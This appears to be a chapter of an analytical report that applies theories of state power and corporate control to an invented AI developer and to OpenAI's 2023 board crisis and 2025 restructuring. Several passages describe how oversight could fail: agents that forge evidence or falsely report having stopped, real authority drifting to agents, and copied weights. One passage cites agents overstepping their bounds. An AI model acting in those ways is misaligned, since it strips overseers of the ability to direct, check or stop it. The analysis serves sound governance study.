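Infrastructural power has grown over the centuries, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. Mann connects the growth with techniques such as the division of labour, coinage, faster communication, and literacy, which lets officials send and store messages. None of these techniques belongs only to states. He also thinks that, in practice, a state that can enforce more rules is more likely to become despotic towards individuals and marginal groups.

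The four writers' categories do not match exactly. Easton and Fishman name parts of a political system, whereas Mann measures two kinds of power, and a new regime may have more or less of either. Weber's staff are people, but Mann's infrastructure also includes roads, coins and records. For an AI developer, it makes sense to define the *leaders* as the highest of Easton's authorities and the *governing institutions* as what Easton and Fishman both call the regime. *Administrative power* combines Weber's staff with Mann's infrastructure, because a company that has lost its records can be as unable to act as one that has lost its employees.

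### When a leader falls and the regime survives

Researchers who want to count these events need coding rules for deciding how to record each case. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) describes a dataset of the *effective leaders* of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, meaning the people who exercised power in practice. The dataset usually codes the prime minister as leader in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential or mixed one, and the party chairman in a communist state, but it departs from this rule when someone else was clearly in charge. For example, Rafael Trujillo remained the ruler of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, although he did not hold the presidency. Version 4.1, which runs to the end of 2015, has 3,409 entries, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R. The case descriptions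 that explain the coding decisions fill almost 900 pages, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page.

Goemans and colleagues also record how each leader gained and lost power. An entry is regular if it follows the country's rules and conventions, and irregular if it breaks them, as in a coup. A third category covers leaders whom another state directly imposes. Exits have matching categories, plus natural death. Each exit is coded separately from the entry that follows it, so if an assassin kills a president and the vice-president takes over as the law provides, the exit is irregular and the entry regular. If a foreign government arranges a coup but local forces carry it out, as in Iran against Mossadeq, the exit is coded as irregular, not as foreign removal. Leaders who gained power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly.

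A leader's irregular exit may be part of a revolution, or it may only replace one general with another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), therefore code regimes instead of leaders. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies. They include informal rules because many dictatorships hide how they really work behind democratic-looking institutions. Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people.

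Under their rules, an autocratic regime begins when someone takes executive power undemocratically, or when an elected government restricts later elections, for instance by arresting its opponents. It also begins if the army keeps popular parties out of an election or dictates important policies to the winner. A regime ends in one of three ways:

- An opponent of the incumbent wins a competitive election and actually takes office.
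- A coup, uprising, civil war, invasion or other use of force replaces the government with one that follows different rules for choosing leaders and policies.
- The ruling group itself changes the basic rules, so that leaders, or the people who select major policies, come from a different group.

When one officer overthrows another in a coup, Geddes and colleagues record a change of leader if the new leader comes from the same inner circle. They record a change of regime if the coup also replaces the circle, for example with officers from another ethnic group in a country where ethnicity is central to politics. Decisions like this involve judgement, but individual coders don't make them. Coders answer factual questions, such as how the regime fell and how many people died, and the researchers decide in advance what the answers mean.

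Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime. After extremists assassinated President Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 ended the monarchy and brought a clerical elite to power. Iran's leadership later passed from Ruhollah Khomeini to Ali Khamenei under the same regime.

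How often leaders and regimes fall depends on how power is arranged. In monarchies, about 5 per cent of rulers and 2 per cent of regimes fell each year. In military dictatorships, the rates were 16 to 20 per cent for leaders and 13 per cent for regimes. But where one man had wide personal discretion, the two rates were close, because the regime consisted of little besides him. Geddes and colleagues calculate that researchers who use leaders' survival as a stand-in for regimes' survival underestimate how long autocracies last by about 50 per cent.

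Neither dataset measures administrative power. Geddes and colleagues have a code for years in which a country had no central government, which captures total collapse. But a state whose officials have quietly stopped following orders would get the same entries as one whose officials obey.

### The same layers in an AI developer

No established framework exists for applying these distinctions inside an AI developer, so the case for doing so rests on analogy. Writers who connect AI with political power have mostly worked on a larger scale. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the separation of powers to society as a whole, treating some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) examines how AI companies and states strengthen or weaken each other. Both frameworks treat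 a company as one actor, which is reasonable for their purposes but hides any struggle between a board, a chief executive and the people who run the computers.

At the invented developer, the leaders are the seven directors, one of whom is the chief executive. A public register may list their names, although the case of Trujillo shows why relying on it is risky. If the founder resigned as chief executive but her successor cleared every decision with her, Goemans and colleagues would probably still code her as the effective leader. For a company, it is clearer to use "leader" only for people who hold the top posts, and to call the founder's influence "real authority", a term from organisation theory for effective control over decisions.

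The governing institutions are the charter, the board with its voting rules, and the shareholders' votes. The test that Geddes and colleagues use for regimes carries over quite well. An outsider can ask who is eligible to become the next chief executive, and who can dismiss or overrule her. If the answers change, the institutions have changed, even if the charter has not. By this test, a chief executive who ignores one board vote has broken the rules, but if she ignores every vote for a year and nobody can stop her, the rule in use has become that the board advises and she decides.

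Administrative power consists of the staff, records, money, computing systems and agents used to carry out decisions. The techniques on Mann's list have rough counterparts here. Agents divide labour when some write code and others test it. Logs and code repositories store decisions, as written records do in a ministry. Computing time is a little like coinage, because whoever allocates it determines which projects can go ahead. An instruction can reach 30,000 agents in seconds, whereas a chief executive might need weeks to persuade 2,000 people through several levels of management.

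Software makes it harder to distinguish institutions from administrative power. A constitution can forbid the president to raise taxes, but officials and judges have to enforce the ban. At a developer, a file of access permissions may both record who can release a model and block everyone else from doing so. The charter is best treated as an institution and the file as part of administrative power. If the charter gives the board the final say on releases but the file gives it to one engineer, the institutions are formally unchanged but administrative power has moved. If the board knows about the mismatch and tolerates it for long enough, the institutions have changed too.

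These layers do not include Easton's political community. Its nearest counterpart is the set of people and assets that make up the company, which changes when two developers merge or one splits in two. It may then be unclear which organisation the questions about leaders and rules refer to, and an assessor should settle that before using the layers.

### Eight combinations

Each layer can change independently of the others. The leaders have changed if different people hold the top posts. The governing institutions have changed if the rules on who leads and what leaders may do are different. Administrative power has changed if it has passed to someone else or broken down.

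| Leaders | Governing institutions | Administrative power | What happens at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Intact | The board approves a release, and staff and agents carry it out. |
| Changed | Intact | Intact | Five directors vote to dismiss the chief executive. Her deputy succeeds her and receives her access the same day. |
| Intact | Changed | Intact | The chief executive, who is also a director, persuades the board to require all seven votes for her dismissal instead of four. |
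| Intact | Intact | Changed | An engineer reroutes the approval of all agents' work through a system that only he can instruct. |
| Changed | Changed | Intact | A larger company buys the developer, brings in its own directors and chief executive, and replaces the charter. Staff and agents keep working. |
| Changed | Intact | Changed | The board replaces the chief executive, but the engineers who run the data centres leave with her and nobody else can operate them. |
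| Intact | Changed | Changed | The chief executive abolishes the board's vote on releases and makes all agents answer to her office instead of to several departments. |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Investors replace the directors, the chief executive and the charter, and move the agents to a data centre that their own staff run. |

When only the leaders change, the event is a *succession*. It can matter a great deal to customers, because the new chief executive may have different aims. But it is a poor example of a company losing control of itself, since a board that dismisses a chief executive and sees her successor take over has shown that its rules work. The main check is whether access was transferred too. If the old chief executive still has the passwords, the event belongs in a different category.

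A change in the institutions alone is easier to miss, because the same person is still giving the orders. If four directors can dismiss the chief executive, and they agree to amend the charter so that doing so also requires her own vote, they lose the ability to remove her without her consent. The amendment may be lawful. In Mann's terms, her despotic power within the company has grown, while the company's infrastructural power has not changed. An amendment that only moves the annual meeting from May to June does not have this effect, because it doesn't change who can lead or who can restrain them.

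If only administrative power moves, outsiders may not see any change. The engineer in the table has no new title, and the directors still meet and vote. For months the system carries out their decisions because the engineer doesn't object to them. The directors will discover the change only if they order something he dislikes or someone inspects the approval system. Meanwhile, the public benefits agency might notice more refusals, but it could not tell them from the effect of a properly approved update.

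This kind of change is probably easier at a heavily automated developer than in a state. To take over a civil service from within, someone would have to win over or intimidate thousands of officials, and some of them would reveal the plan. At the developer, a single change of settings may be enough. Administrative power can also break down without passing to anyone, for instance if the permission records become corrupt and the agents stop accepting instructions. The directors would then be as helpless as in the engineer's case, but nobody would have gained the power they lost.

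The sale to a larger company shows why Weber's remark about occupying armies applies to business. The buyer replaces seven people at the top, and the organisation's 2,000 staff and 30,000 agents keep working. This makes the governing institutions worth fighting over, because whoever can lawfully appoint the leaders gains control of the rest of the organisation with little effort.

If all three layers change, the old developer usually still exists in law. The company keeps its name, debts and contracts, including the one with the benefits agency, much as Iran remained the same country in law after 1979. But any assurance the old management gave about its control over the models is now out of date, because it depended on people, rules and administrative machinery that are no longer in place.

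The order of the changes can indicate how they happened. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer acquires the shares first, then replaces the directors and executives, and receives the passwords last. If the passwords change hands first and the directors resign a week later, the people with the passwords may have forced them out. An investigator should therefore date the change in each layer separately. The order is only a clue, and it does not establish whether anyone had the right to make the changes.

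### Where a company differs from a state

Companies rarely have armies, though Singh and Reuel mention the British East India Company, which had a private army and collected taxes. A chief executive who refuses to leave an AI developer cannot hold off the police, so conclusions about states that depend on who commands the troops do not carry over to developers. The layers still apply, because none of them is defined by force. Mann sets aside the part of Weber's definition that ties the state to military force, and most of the techniques on his list are peaceful. At a developer, the closest equivalent to control of the troops is control of the accounts that can lock everyone else out.

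A company is also subject to a state's courts, which can strike down an unlawful change to its charter. A dictator who rewrites the constitution may face no judge with the power to stop him. According to Singh and Reuel, states can also fine AI companies, break up monopolies, require outside safety evaluations, and restrict access to chips or the electricity grid. Companies can resist by lobbying, threatening to move abroad or keeping the details of their models secret. But a change in a developer's institutions is generally less final than a change of regime, and a record of a change at a developer should note whether a court could still reverse it.

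Courts offer less protection when only administrative power has moved. A judge acts only when somebody brings a case, and nobody will bring one over a change that nobody has noticed, so administrative power can still pass unseen to someone else. Even a judgment in the board's favour has to take effect through the company's systems. A court can threaten an engineer with prison until he hands over the passwords, but it can't threaten software in a comparable way.

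Staff can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country. This gives them influence that isn't written in any charter, since a chief executive who expects half the engineers to resign may abandon a plan the board has approved. It also weakens Weber's point about the occupying army, because a buyer who replaces the people at the top may find that those below them have gone to a competitor.

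But this check depends on how much the company needs its staff. If agents can do most of the work, resignations do less harm to the leaders, and a new owner can count on the company to keep running without the people who built it. Automation would then make a developer more like Weber's bureaucracy than companies have usually been. Leaders and administrative power would remain separate, but an assessor has to find out which staff the developer could not do without.

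Agents differ from officials more fundamentally because developers can retrain and copy them. A new ruler inherits officials with their own memories, loyalties and scruples, and may need years to replace them, whereas a developer can retrain a model and soon have all its agents running the new version. Agents with the same weights are also likely to share the same faults, so there may be none that refuses to go along with the others, as an individual official might. The distinction between the layers still holds, but it needs a shorter time scale. Geddes and colleagues assign each country a status for a whole year, but administrative power at a developer could move and move back in an afternoon.

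The table does not account for copying. An official who defects leaves a vacancy, but a thief who copies the developer's weights can set up his own agents while the developer's agents carry on as before. All three of the developer's layers would then be intact, and the developer would fall under the table's first row, an ordinary year. An assessor therefore also needs to ask whether anyone else has a working copy of part of the developer's administrative power.

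Mann describes a bureaucracy as having great organisational capacity but being unable to set its own goals. The agents belong in the administrative layer only if something similar is true of them. METR's inquiry in early 2026 found agents overstepping their bounds but no real case of an egregious bid for lasting power, which suggests that they were unreliable staff rather than rulers. If agents came to decide who could be chief executive, or which board votes took effect, the governing institutions would have changed too, even if the same seven people still held the top posts. It would then be a mistake to keep recording the agents only as administrative power.

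## Formal authority and real authority

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. AI agents could have real authority over much of what a developer does without ever choosing its chief executive, if the people with formal authority approve whatever the agents propose. In large companies, people held formal authority without real authority long before any company used AI.

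### Owners who do not control their company

In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means (1932) distinguish three functions: having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it and doing the work of running it. A farmer who works her own land performs all three. In the nineteenth century, the owners of industry left much of the work of running it to hired managers. In the large corporation, they lost the power as well. Their book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, describes companies with tens or even hundreds of thousands of owners. These owners still expect a share of the profits, but hardly any of them can tell the managers what to do.

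Managers can control a company even when shareholders formally elect its directors. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, explains that a small shareholder could stay away from the election, attend and cast a vote that would count for almost nothing, or sign her vote over to a committee. The existing managers chose the committee, so they could in effect choose their own successors. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder owned about a third of one per cent of the stock. Means estimated that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies, and that the companies they controlled held 58 per cent of the combined wealth of all 200. He warned that many of his classifications were only careful guesses.

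For practical purposes, Means locates control in whoever can actually select the board or a majority of it, through votes or pressure. It can be hard to tell who that is until control is contested. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the votes at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had largely controlled it for years. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused, and the board supported him. Rockefeller had to write to the other shareholders to ask for their votes. Four days before the election in 1929, both sides were reportedly claiming majority support. Rockefeller won with 65 per cent of the votes cast, and Stewart left.

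Berle and Means doubted that profit-seeking controllers would serve the owners. Suppose a man who owns 60 per cent of a company sells it property and makes $1 million at the company's expense. As a shareholder he bears $600,000 of the loss, so he is still $400,000 better off. If he owned only 1 per cent, he would be $990,000 better off.

### Subordinates with information and access

People well below the managers can also hold power. In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have more power than their positions give them. He traced it to their access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", such as equipment. An executive's secretary may have no right to decide who sees the executive, but can influence it by keeping the diary. Mechanic also attributed this power to personal qualities, such as effort and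 skill, and to features of the organisation, such as how central a person's position is and how hard they are to replace.

AI agents at a developer may have extensive access to information and equipment. The developer can easily replace any single agent by starting another copy, but the agents as a group may be very hard to replace if the staff no longer understand the code. The agents also don't need ambition to gain influence. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the machine doesn't understand its role as a human would.

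### The Aghion–Tirole model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) use a small mathematical model to explain how information separates the two kinds of authority. A superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none, choosing from at least three that look alike at first. Each project has a profit for the superior and a private benefit for the subordinate, such as better career prospects. Doing nothing gives both of them zero. Some projects are bad enough that neither person would pick a project blindly.

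Both then investigate. The superior learns the value of every project with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability *e*. Raising these probabilities takes effort, with disutility *G*(*E*) for the superior and *g*(*e*) for the subordinate. The subordinate proposes a project if he has learned anything, and the superior, who has formal authority, decides.

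If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate has proposed. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves his proposal, because she expects to gain from it and would gain nothing by refusing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is.

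The cost of this to the superior depends on how well their interests match. Let *B* be her profit from her favourite project and *b* his benefit from his own favourite. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect a profit of α × *B*. If hers goes ahead, he can expect a benefit of β × *b*. The *congruence parameters* α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1. In a simple special case they are equal, and give the probability that both people prefer the same project. The payoffs are:

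- Superior: *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − *G*(*E*)
- Subordinate: *E* × β × *b* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *b* − *g*(*e*)

In each line, the first term covers cases where the superior decides, the second covers cases where the subordinate decides, and the third is the cost of investigating. Two examples show how much real authority can shift while the superior keeps formal authority.

| | *E* = 0.9, *e* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 |
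|---|---|---|
| Probability that the superior decides | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the subordinate decides | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Probability that nothing happens | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Superior's payoff before costs, if α = 1 | 0.95*B* | 0.91*B* |
| Superior's payoff before costs, if α = 0.2 | 0.91*B* | 0.26*B* |

In the second example, a superior gives up very little if her subordinate wants exactly what she wants, and she saves most of the effort of investigating. If their interests rarely match, she loses almost three-quarters of what she could have gained.

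Each person's effort depends on the other's. The superior's gain from a small increase in *E* is proportional to (1 − α*e*) × *B*, so she investigates less as her subordinate becomes more capable or more trustworthy. If α is 0.9, an increase in *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this product from 0.55*B* to 0.19*B*. The subordinate's gain from a small increase in *e* is proportional to (1 − *E*) × *b*, so he makes less effort if he expects her to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm does best when the superior has more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they are then more confident that their ideas will be adopted. Urgency also makes her investigate less, because she has less time before she must approve something.

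If the superior gave the subordinate the formal right to decide, the subordinate would decide whenever he was informed, which happens with probability *e*. If their efforts stayed the same, his share of decisions would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 in the first example, but only from 0.81 to 0.9 in the second. The formal right makes a difference only when both people are informed, so a superior who is seldom informed gains little from holding it.

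### A manager who approves research plans

Suppose a research manager at the invented developer handles ten research questions a week. She has time to master nine, and her agents find a workable plan for half of the ten. Two years later she handles 100 questions a week and masters ten, while better agents find a workable plan for 90 of the 100. If the model applies, the agents' choice prevails on about 5% of questions at first and 81% two years later. In both years she signed every plan that went ahead, so an auditor who checked only signatures would find no change.

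Part of Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI agents badly. A human subordinate may stop looking for good projects if his superior keeps rejecting them, but an agent's success in finding plans depends mainly on its training and computing time. A manager therefore has less reason to hold back from checking agents than Aghion and Tirole suggest. Their account of the superior still applies well. As the agents improve, each hour the manager spends checking them is less likely to change the outcome, and she has other things to do, so real authority can pass to the agents even if none of them seeks it.

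The manager also has to estimate α, which measures how well the subordinate's interests match hers. Aghion and Tirole assume that the superior knows α, which is reasonable when the two have worked together for ten years. A manager who receives a new version of an AI model can estimate α only from the plans she has checked, and the better the early plans look, the fewer she will check later.

Counting a manager's refusals would not show who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates may withhold proposals they expect their superior to reject. A manager who never refuses a plan may be approving whatever she is given, or her subordinates may have learned exactly what she wants.

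### When delegation becomes loss of control

Aghion and Tirole call the superior's reduced influence a "loss of control". This is too strong if loss of control means that someone no longer has a reliable way to direct, change or stop something. The manager with 100 questions a week still has three such ways. She can refuse a plan, take the time to understand any plan fully, or replace the agents with other agents or with people. She has delegated most of the decisions but can still take back any one of them.

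She cannot take back all of them at once, because she has time to master only ten. Whether she has control therefore depends on the goal. She can stop a particular line of research, but she cannot ensure that no bad plan ever goes ahead. If she could ensure this when she had ten questions a week, she has lost that ability, and her employer should say so instead of citing her signature as evidence of control.

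The power to refuse can still matter even though an uninformed superior in the model never has a reason to use it. Whether it would work if used depends on three assumptions in the model that may be false in practice.

In the basic model, the subordinate may propose his favourite project, but his proposals are still worth approving on average. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which one of the relevant projects would harm the superior. An uninformed superior can then refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves that it is not the harmful one, but only if she can verify his evidence.

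Suppose each good plan gains the developer one unit and each harmful plan loses it five. If one plan in ten is harmful, approving 100 plans brings 90 − 50 = 40 units, so the manager should keep approving them. If one in five is harmful, approving 100 brings 80 − 100 = −20 units, so she should refuse them all. Agents that can forge the evidence can prevent her from knowing which situation she is in. If every record she might consult also passes through those agents, working longer hours won't make her better informed.

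At that point she can no longer direct the research reliably, but she may still be able to stop it, since she can refuse every plan without understanding any of them. She loses this ability too if the agents can falsely report that they have stopped and nobody else can check the machines.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior loses nothing by overruling the subordinate. They relax this assumption with *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate starts a project without approval and the superior can reverse it later at a loss. She does so only when she would gain more from the reversal than she would lose. They compare this to a president whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. If an agent has already used three weeks of computing time on a training run, the manager will let a mediocre run finish but should still stop a dangerous one.

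A superior can therefore still be in control when using her authority would cause heavy losses, as long as she can bear them when the stakes are high enough. She has lost control when she cannot bear them at all, or when they would destroy what she wanted to protect. The organisation should decide in advance how much loss and delay is acceptable.

In the model, a superior can safely refuse a proposal because doing nothing gives everyone a payoff of zero and the superior can choose among competing subordinates. Both conditions may fail at an AI developer. If the agents also repair the computing systems, stopping them could shut down services that customers rely on. Mechanic's point about replaceability also applies, because replacing 100 agents with 100 copies of the same AI model gives the manager no real alternative. A competitor's model may need months to learn the code, and people could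 take over only if enough of them still know how to do the work.

The three assumptions can fail separately. A manager whose agents are honest has still lost control of a project if stopping it would cost too much and she cannot find anyone else to run it. But the failure of one assumption does not always mean loss of control, because a manager who cannot trust her agents' reports may still be able to switch them off easily. Delegation becomes loss of control when a manager could once overrule her agents at an acceptable cost and within an acceptable time, but no longer can.

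### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated five days later. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. When it needed more capital, it set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell investors shares in future profits, while the non-profit's board remained in charge of the whole organisation. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, this board owed its duties to the charity's purposes and had no shareholders to answer to. Typically, only the directors of such a non-profit and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

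The directors therefore had unusual freedom to act. They dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had lost their confidence. TIME reports that Altman had helped design the structure that gave them this power because he wanted to insulate the development of powerful AI from market incentives.

Employees threatened to leave en masse and take jobs at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Microsoft assured them all of jobs and played a central role in the negotiations to bring Altman back. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Venture capitalists added to the pressure. Many employees held shares that could make them rich, but outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy those shares and considering valuing them at zero.

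Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the directors who left were more focused on AI safety than their replacements, who came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman the way Stewart had disputed Rockefeller's hold on Standard Oil. The basic Aghion–Tirole model doesn't explain what happened either, because the directors did not approve a proposal out of ignorance. They made their own choice and could not make it last. The model assumes that whoever holds formal authority can overrule others freely and has a usable alternative, and both assumptions failed. If the directors had stood firm, they might have kept formal authority over an organisation with few staff, while much of the same work continued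 at Microsoft, where they could neither direct nor stop it.

Accounts differ on why so many people opposed the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasises money. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, who have the motives of shareholders and can also cripple a company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. The falling value of employees' shares supports this explanation, but staff could also have supported Altman because they trusted him or thought his dismissal was a mistake. The chapter presents its explanation as speculation and concedes that outsiders may never fully understand the events.

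The directors' motives are also open to interpretation. One former director said that the aim of dismissing Altman was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to pursue its mission. This does not explain what he had done to lose the board's confidence. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both voted to dismiss him, later wrote that self-regulation by AI companies would prove "unenforceable" without external oversight, especially under pressure from immense profit incentives.

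Sources also disagree about whether OpenAI's structure was to blame. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. TIME explains that Anthropic's directors have duties to its shareholders, so they probably could not take as drastic a step as OpenAI's board did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that Anthropic is exposed to the same pressure from employees and large technology companies. Both could be right, because a board that never dares to dismiss its chief executive will never be forced to reinstate one.

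The directors wanted OpenAI to pursue its mission under a different chief executive, and they had no reliable way to achieve that. They kept control only in the narrow sense that they chose to give way and could have refused to reinstate Altman. Under the test that Means proposes, the employees and Microsoft also shared control of the company, because their pressure helped to determine who sat on the board.

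It is harder to say when the directors lost the ability to replace the chief executive and keep the organisation running, or whether they ever had it. While OpenAI was funded by donations, a board that dismissed the chief executive would not have faced employees with valuable shares or a supplier ready to hire them all. OpenAI acquired both as it sought capital, years before its restructuring in 2025. If the board ever had this ability, it had probably lost it before November 2023, although its formal authority had not changed.

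## When an AI developer changes hands

An AI developer *changes hands* when the power to decide its most important matters passes from one person or group to another and stays there. These matters include who leads the company, how it spends its money, which models it trains and who may use them. The right to run the company, or the power behind that right, passes to someone else, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 had an undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. A succession is not a change of hands if the board that chose the new chief executive can also dismiss her.

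A change of hands is a *lawful transfer* if it follows the rules in force at the time, as a sale or an inheritance normally does. It is a *seizure* if it breaks them, for example if someone forges the share register or a dismissed chief executive stays in her office and staff keep obeying her. A court may take a year to decide which it was, and until then the record should describe the change as disputed.

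### Legal tests of control

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, defines control of a company in Rule 12b-2 (*§ 240.12b–2 Definitions*, 2024) as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies". The power may be direct or indirect, and may come from voting shares, a contract or some other source.

The European Union's Merger Regulation (2004) has a similar test, and applies when control of a company changes "on a lasting basis". Control consists of rights, contracts or any other means that let someone exercise *decisive influence* on the company. It belongs to whoever holds those rights or can exercise them without holding them. If a billionaire buys a developer through a friend who votes as he asks, the billionaire, not the friend, has control.

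The European Union's (2008) guidance on the Regulation does not require proof that the controller has used this influence or ever will, but the possibility of using it must be effective. A right that exists only on paper would therefore not meet the European test. An American rule on foreign investment, the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, also covers power "whether or not exercised", and it may exclude such paper rights too.

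Under the European guidance, the power to approve the budget, the business plan and the appointment of senior managers usually counts as enough influence, even if the controller takes no part in running the company day to day. A veto over winding up the company does not count, because minority investors commonly have one to protect their money.

Someone who can only block decisions can meet the European test. If one shareholder has half the votes and several smaller shareholders have the rest, that shareholder can't pass a business plan alone but can block anyone else's. The guidance calls this negative sole control. An assessor should therefore record whether a new controller can reliably direct the company or only reliably block its decisions.

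A contract can also confer control if it covers a company's management and resources and lasts long enough. In past cases, the European Commission accepted contracts of eight years and of ten to fifteen years, but not one of three years. Economic dependence confers control only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a very important long-term supply agreement is combined with structural links between the companies. An AI developer that rents all its computing power from one supplier is therefore not automatically under that supplier's control. The case for control is stronger if the supplier also owns shares in the developer and has a say in its budget.

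Merger law is a poor guide to the power of employees. The European guidance disregards the powers that national laws give to employees' representatives, because the Regulation covers influence that comes from rights, assets, contracts or equivalent means. Yet in 2023 OpenAI's employees helped decide who sat on its board by threatening to resign en masse. Anyone assessing who controls an AI developer should therefore count key staff among the possible controllers.

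### Why counting shares is not enough

Suppose an investor owns 35 per cent of the votes in the invented developer and thousands of small shareholders own the rest. If holders of only 60 per cent of the votes usually take part in meetings, the investor casts 35 ÷ 60, or about 58 per cent, of the votes cast. Under the European Union's guidance, a minority shareholder with a stable majority at meetings has sole control. If participation rises to 80 per cent, the investor casts only about 44 per cent and can lose control without selling any shares.

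A majority shareholder can also lack control. If the charter requires 75 per cent of the votes for strategic decisions, an investor with 60 per cent can block them but cannot pass them alone. Control can even pass to someone who has done nothing to get it. When one of two equal owners leaves, for example, the other may become the sole controller.

A buyer may also take over the business without buying the shares. A larger company could hire 1,900 of the invented developer's 2,000 employees, license its models and take over its customer contracts. Under the European guidance, acquiring assets counts as acquiring control only if the assets make up a business with its own sales. These assets can include staff and know-how, but a non-exclusive licence is never enough by itself. In this example, most of the business has changed hands, although the old board still governs a company with 100 employees.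 A customer such as the benefits agency should therefore ask who owns the developer and who now employs the people who maintain its model.

### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

OpenAI's restructuring shows how far ownership and control can diverge. Under the structure it adopted in 2019, a non-profit controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the subsidiary from the non-profit, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

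Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original proposal, compared the three arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's share of the business | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9–19%, according to reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold |
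| Non-profit's control | Control at the level of management | Only the powers of a minority shareholder | Appoints all the company's directors, can remove them, and has the final say on safety and security |
| Priority of the mission over profit | In all decisions | None | In safety and security decisions |

OpenAI's non-profit had the most control when its share of the company was smallest, and its control has narrowed while its share has grown about thirteenfold. Microsoft has 27 per cent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). That is slightly more than the non-profit has, but only the non-profit appoints the directors.

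The non-profit's power to remove directors is less exclusive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions that the non-profit can remove directors but not that shareholders can too. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the non-profit may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

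If each share carries one vote and the threshold counts all shares, shareholders who want to remove a director against the non-profit's wishes need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points. They would need Microsoft's support, because the other shareholders together hold only 47. With enough votes, they could remove a director for putting the mission before their profits, but the non-profit would choose the replacement, so they could not install someone who puts profits first.

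The non-profit passes the SEC's test and the European one before and after the restructuring, because it can decide who directs the company. OpenAI did not change hands, but its governing institutions changed. The company's board now makes many commercial decisions that the non-profit could once have made itself. Under the original proposal, the non-profit would have lost the power to choose the board, so OpenAI would have changed hands, though lawfully.

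Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI non-profit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. Weissman's observation does not refute this, because the non-profit could have control without using it. The record would be the same whether the non-profit agreed with the company on everything or didn't dare to object.

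The overlap between the two boards is a better reason for doubt. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the non-profit's power to dismiss them is of little use, because they would be dismissing themselves. The attorneys general foresaw this problem. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair cannot be a director of the company, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, the non-profit must also have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board.

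Two directors can object, but they cannot win a vote on a larger board by themselves. The formal test is met, but the evidence for an *effective* power to replace the company's board is weaker. The committee's power to stop a release is easier to check, because the non-profit could demonstrate it with a drill or an actual refusal.

### When a government dictates terms

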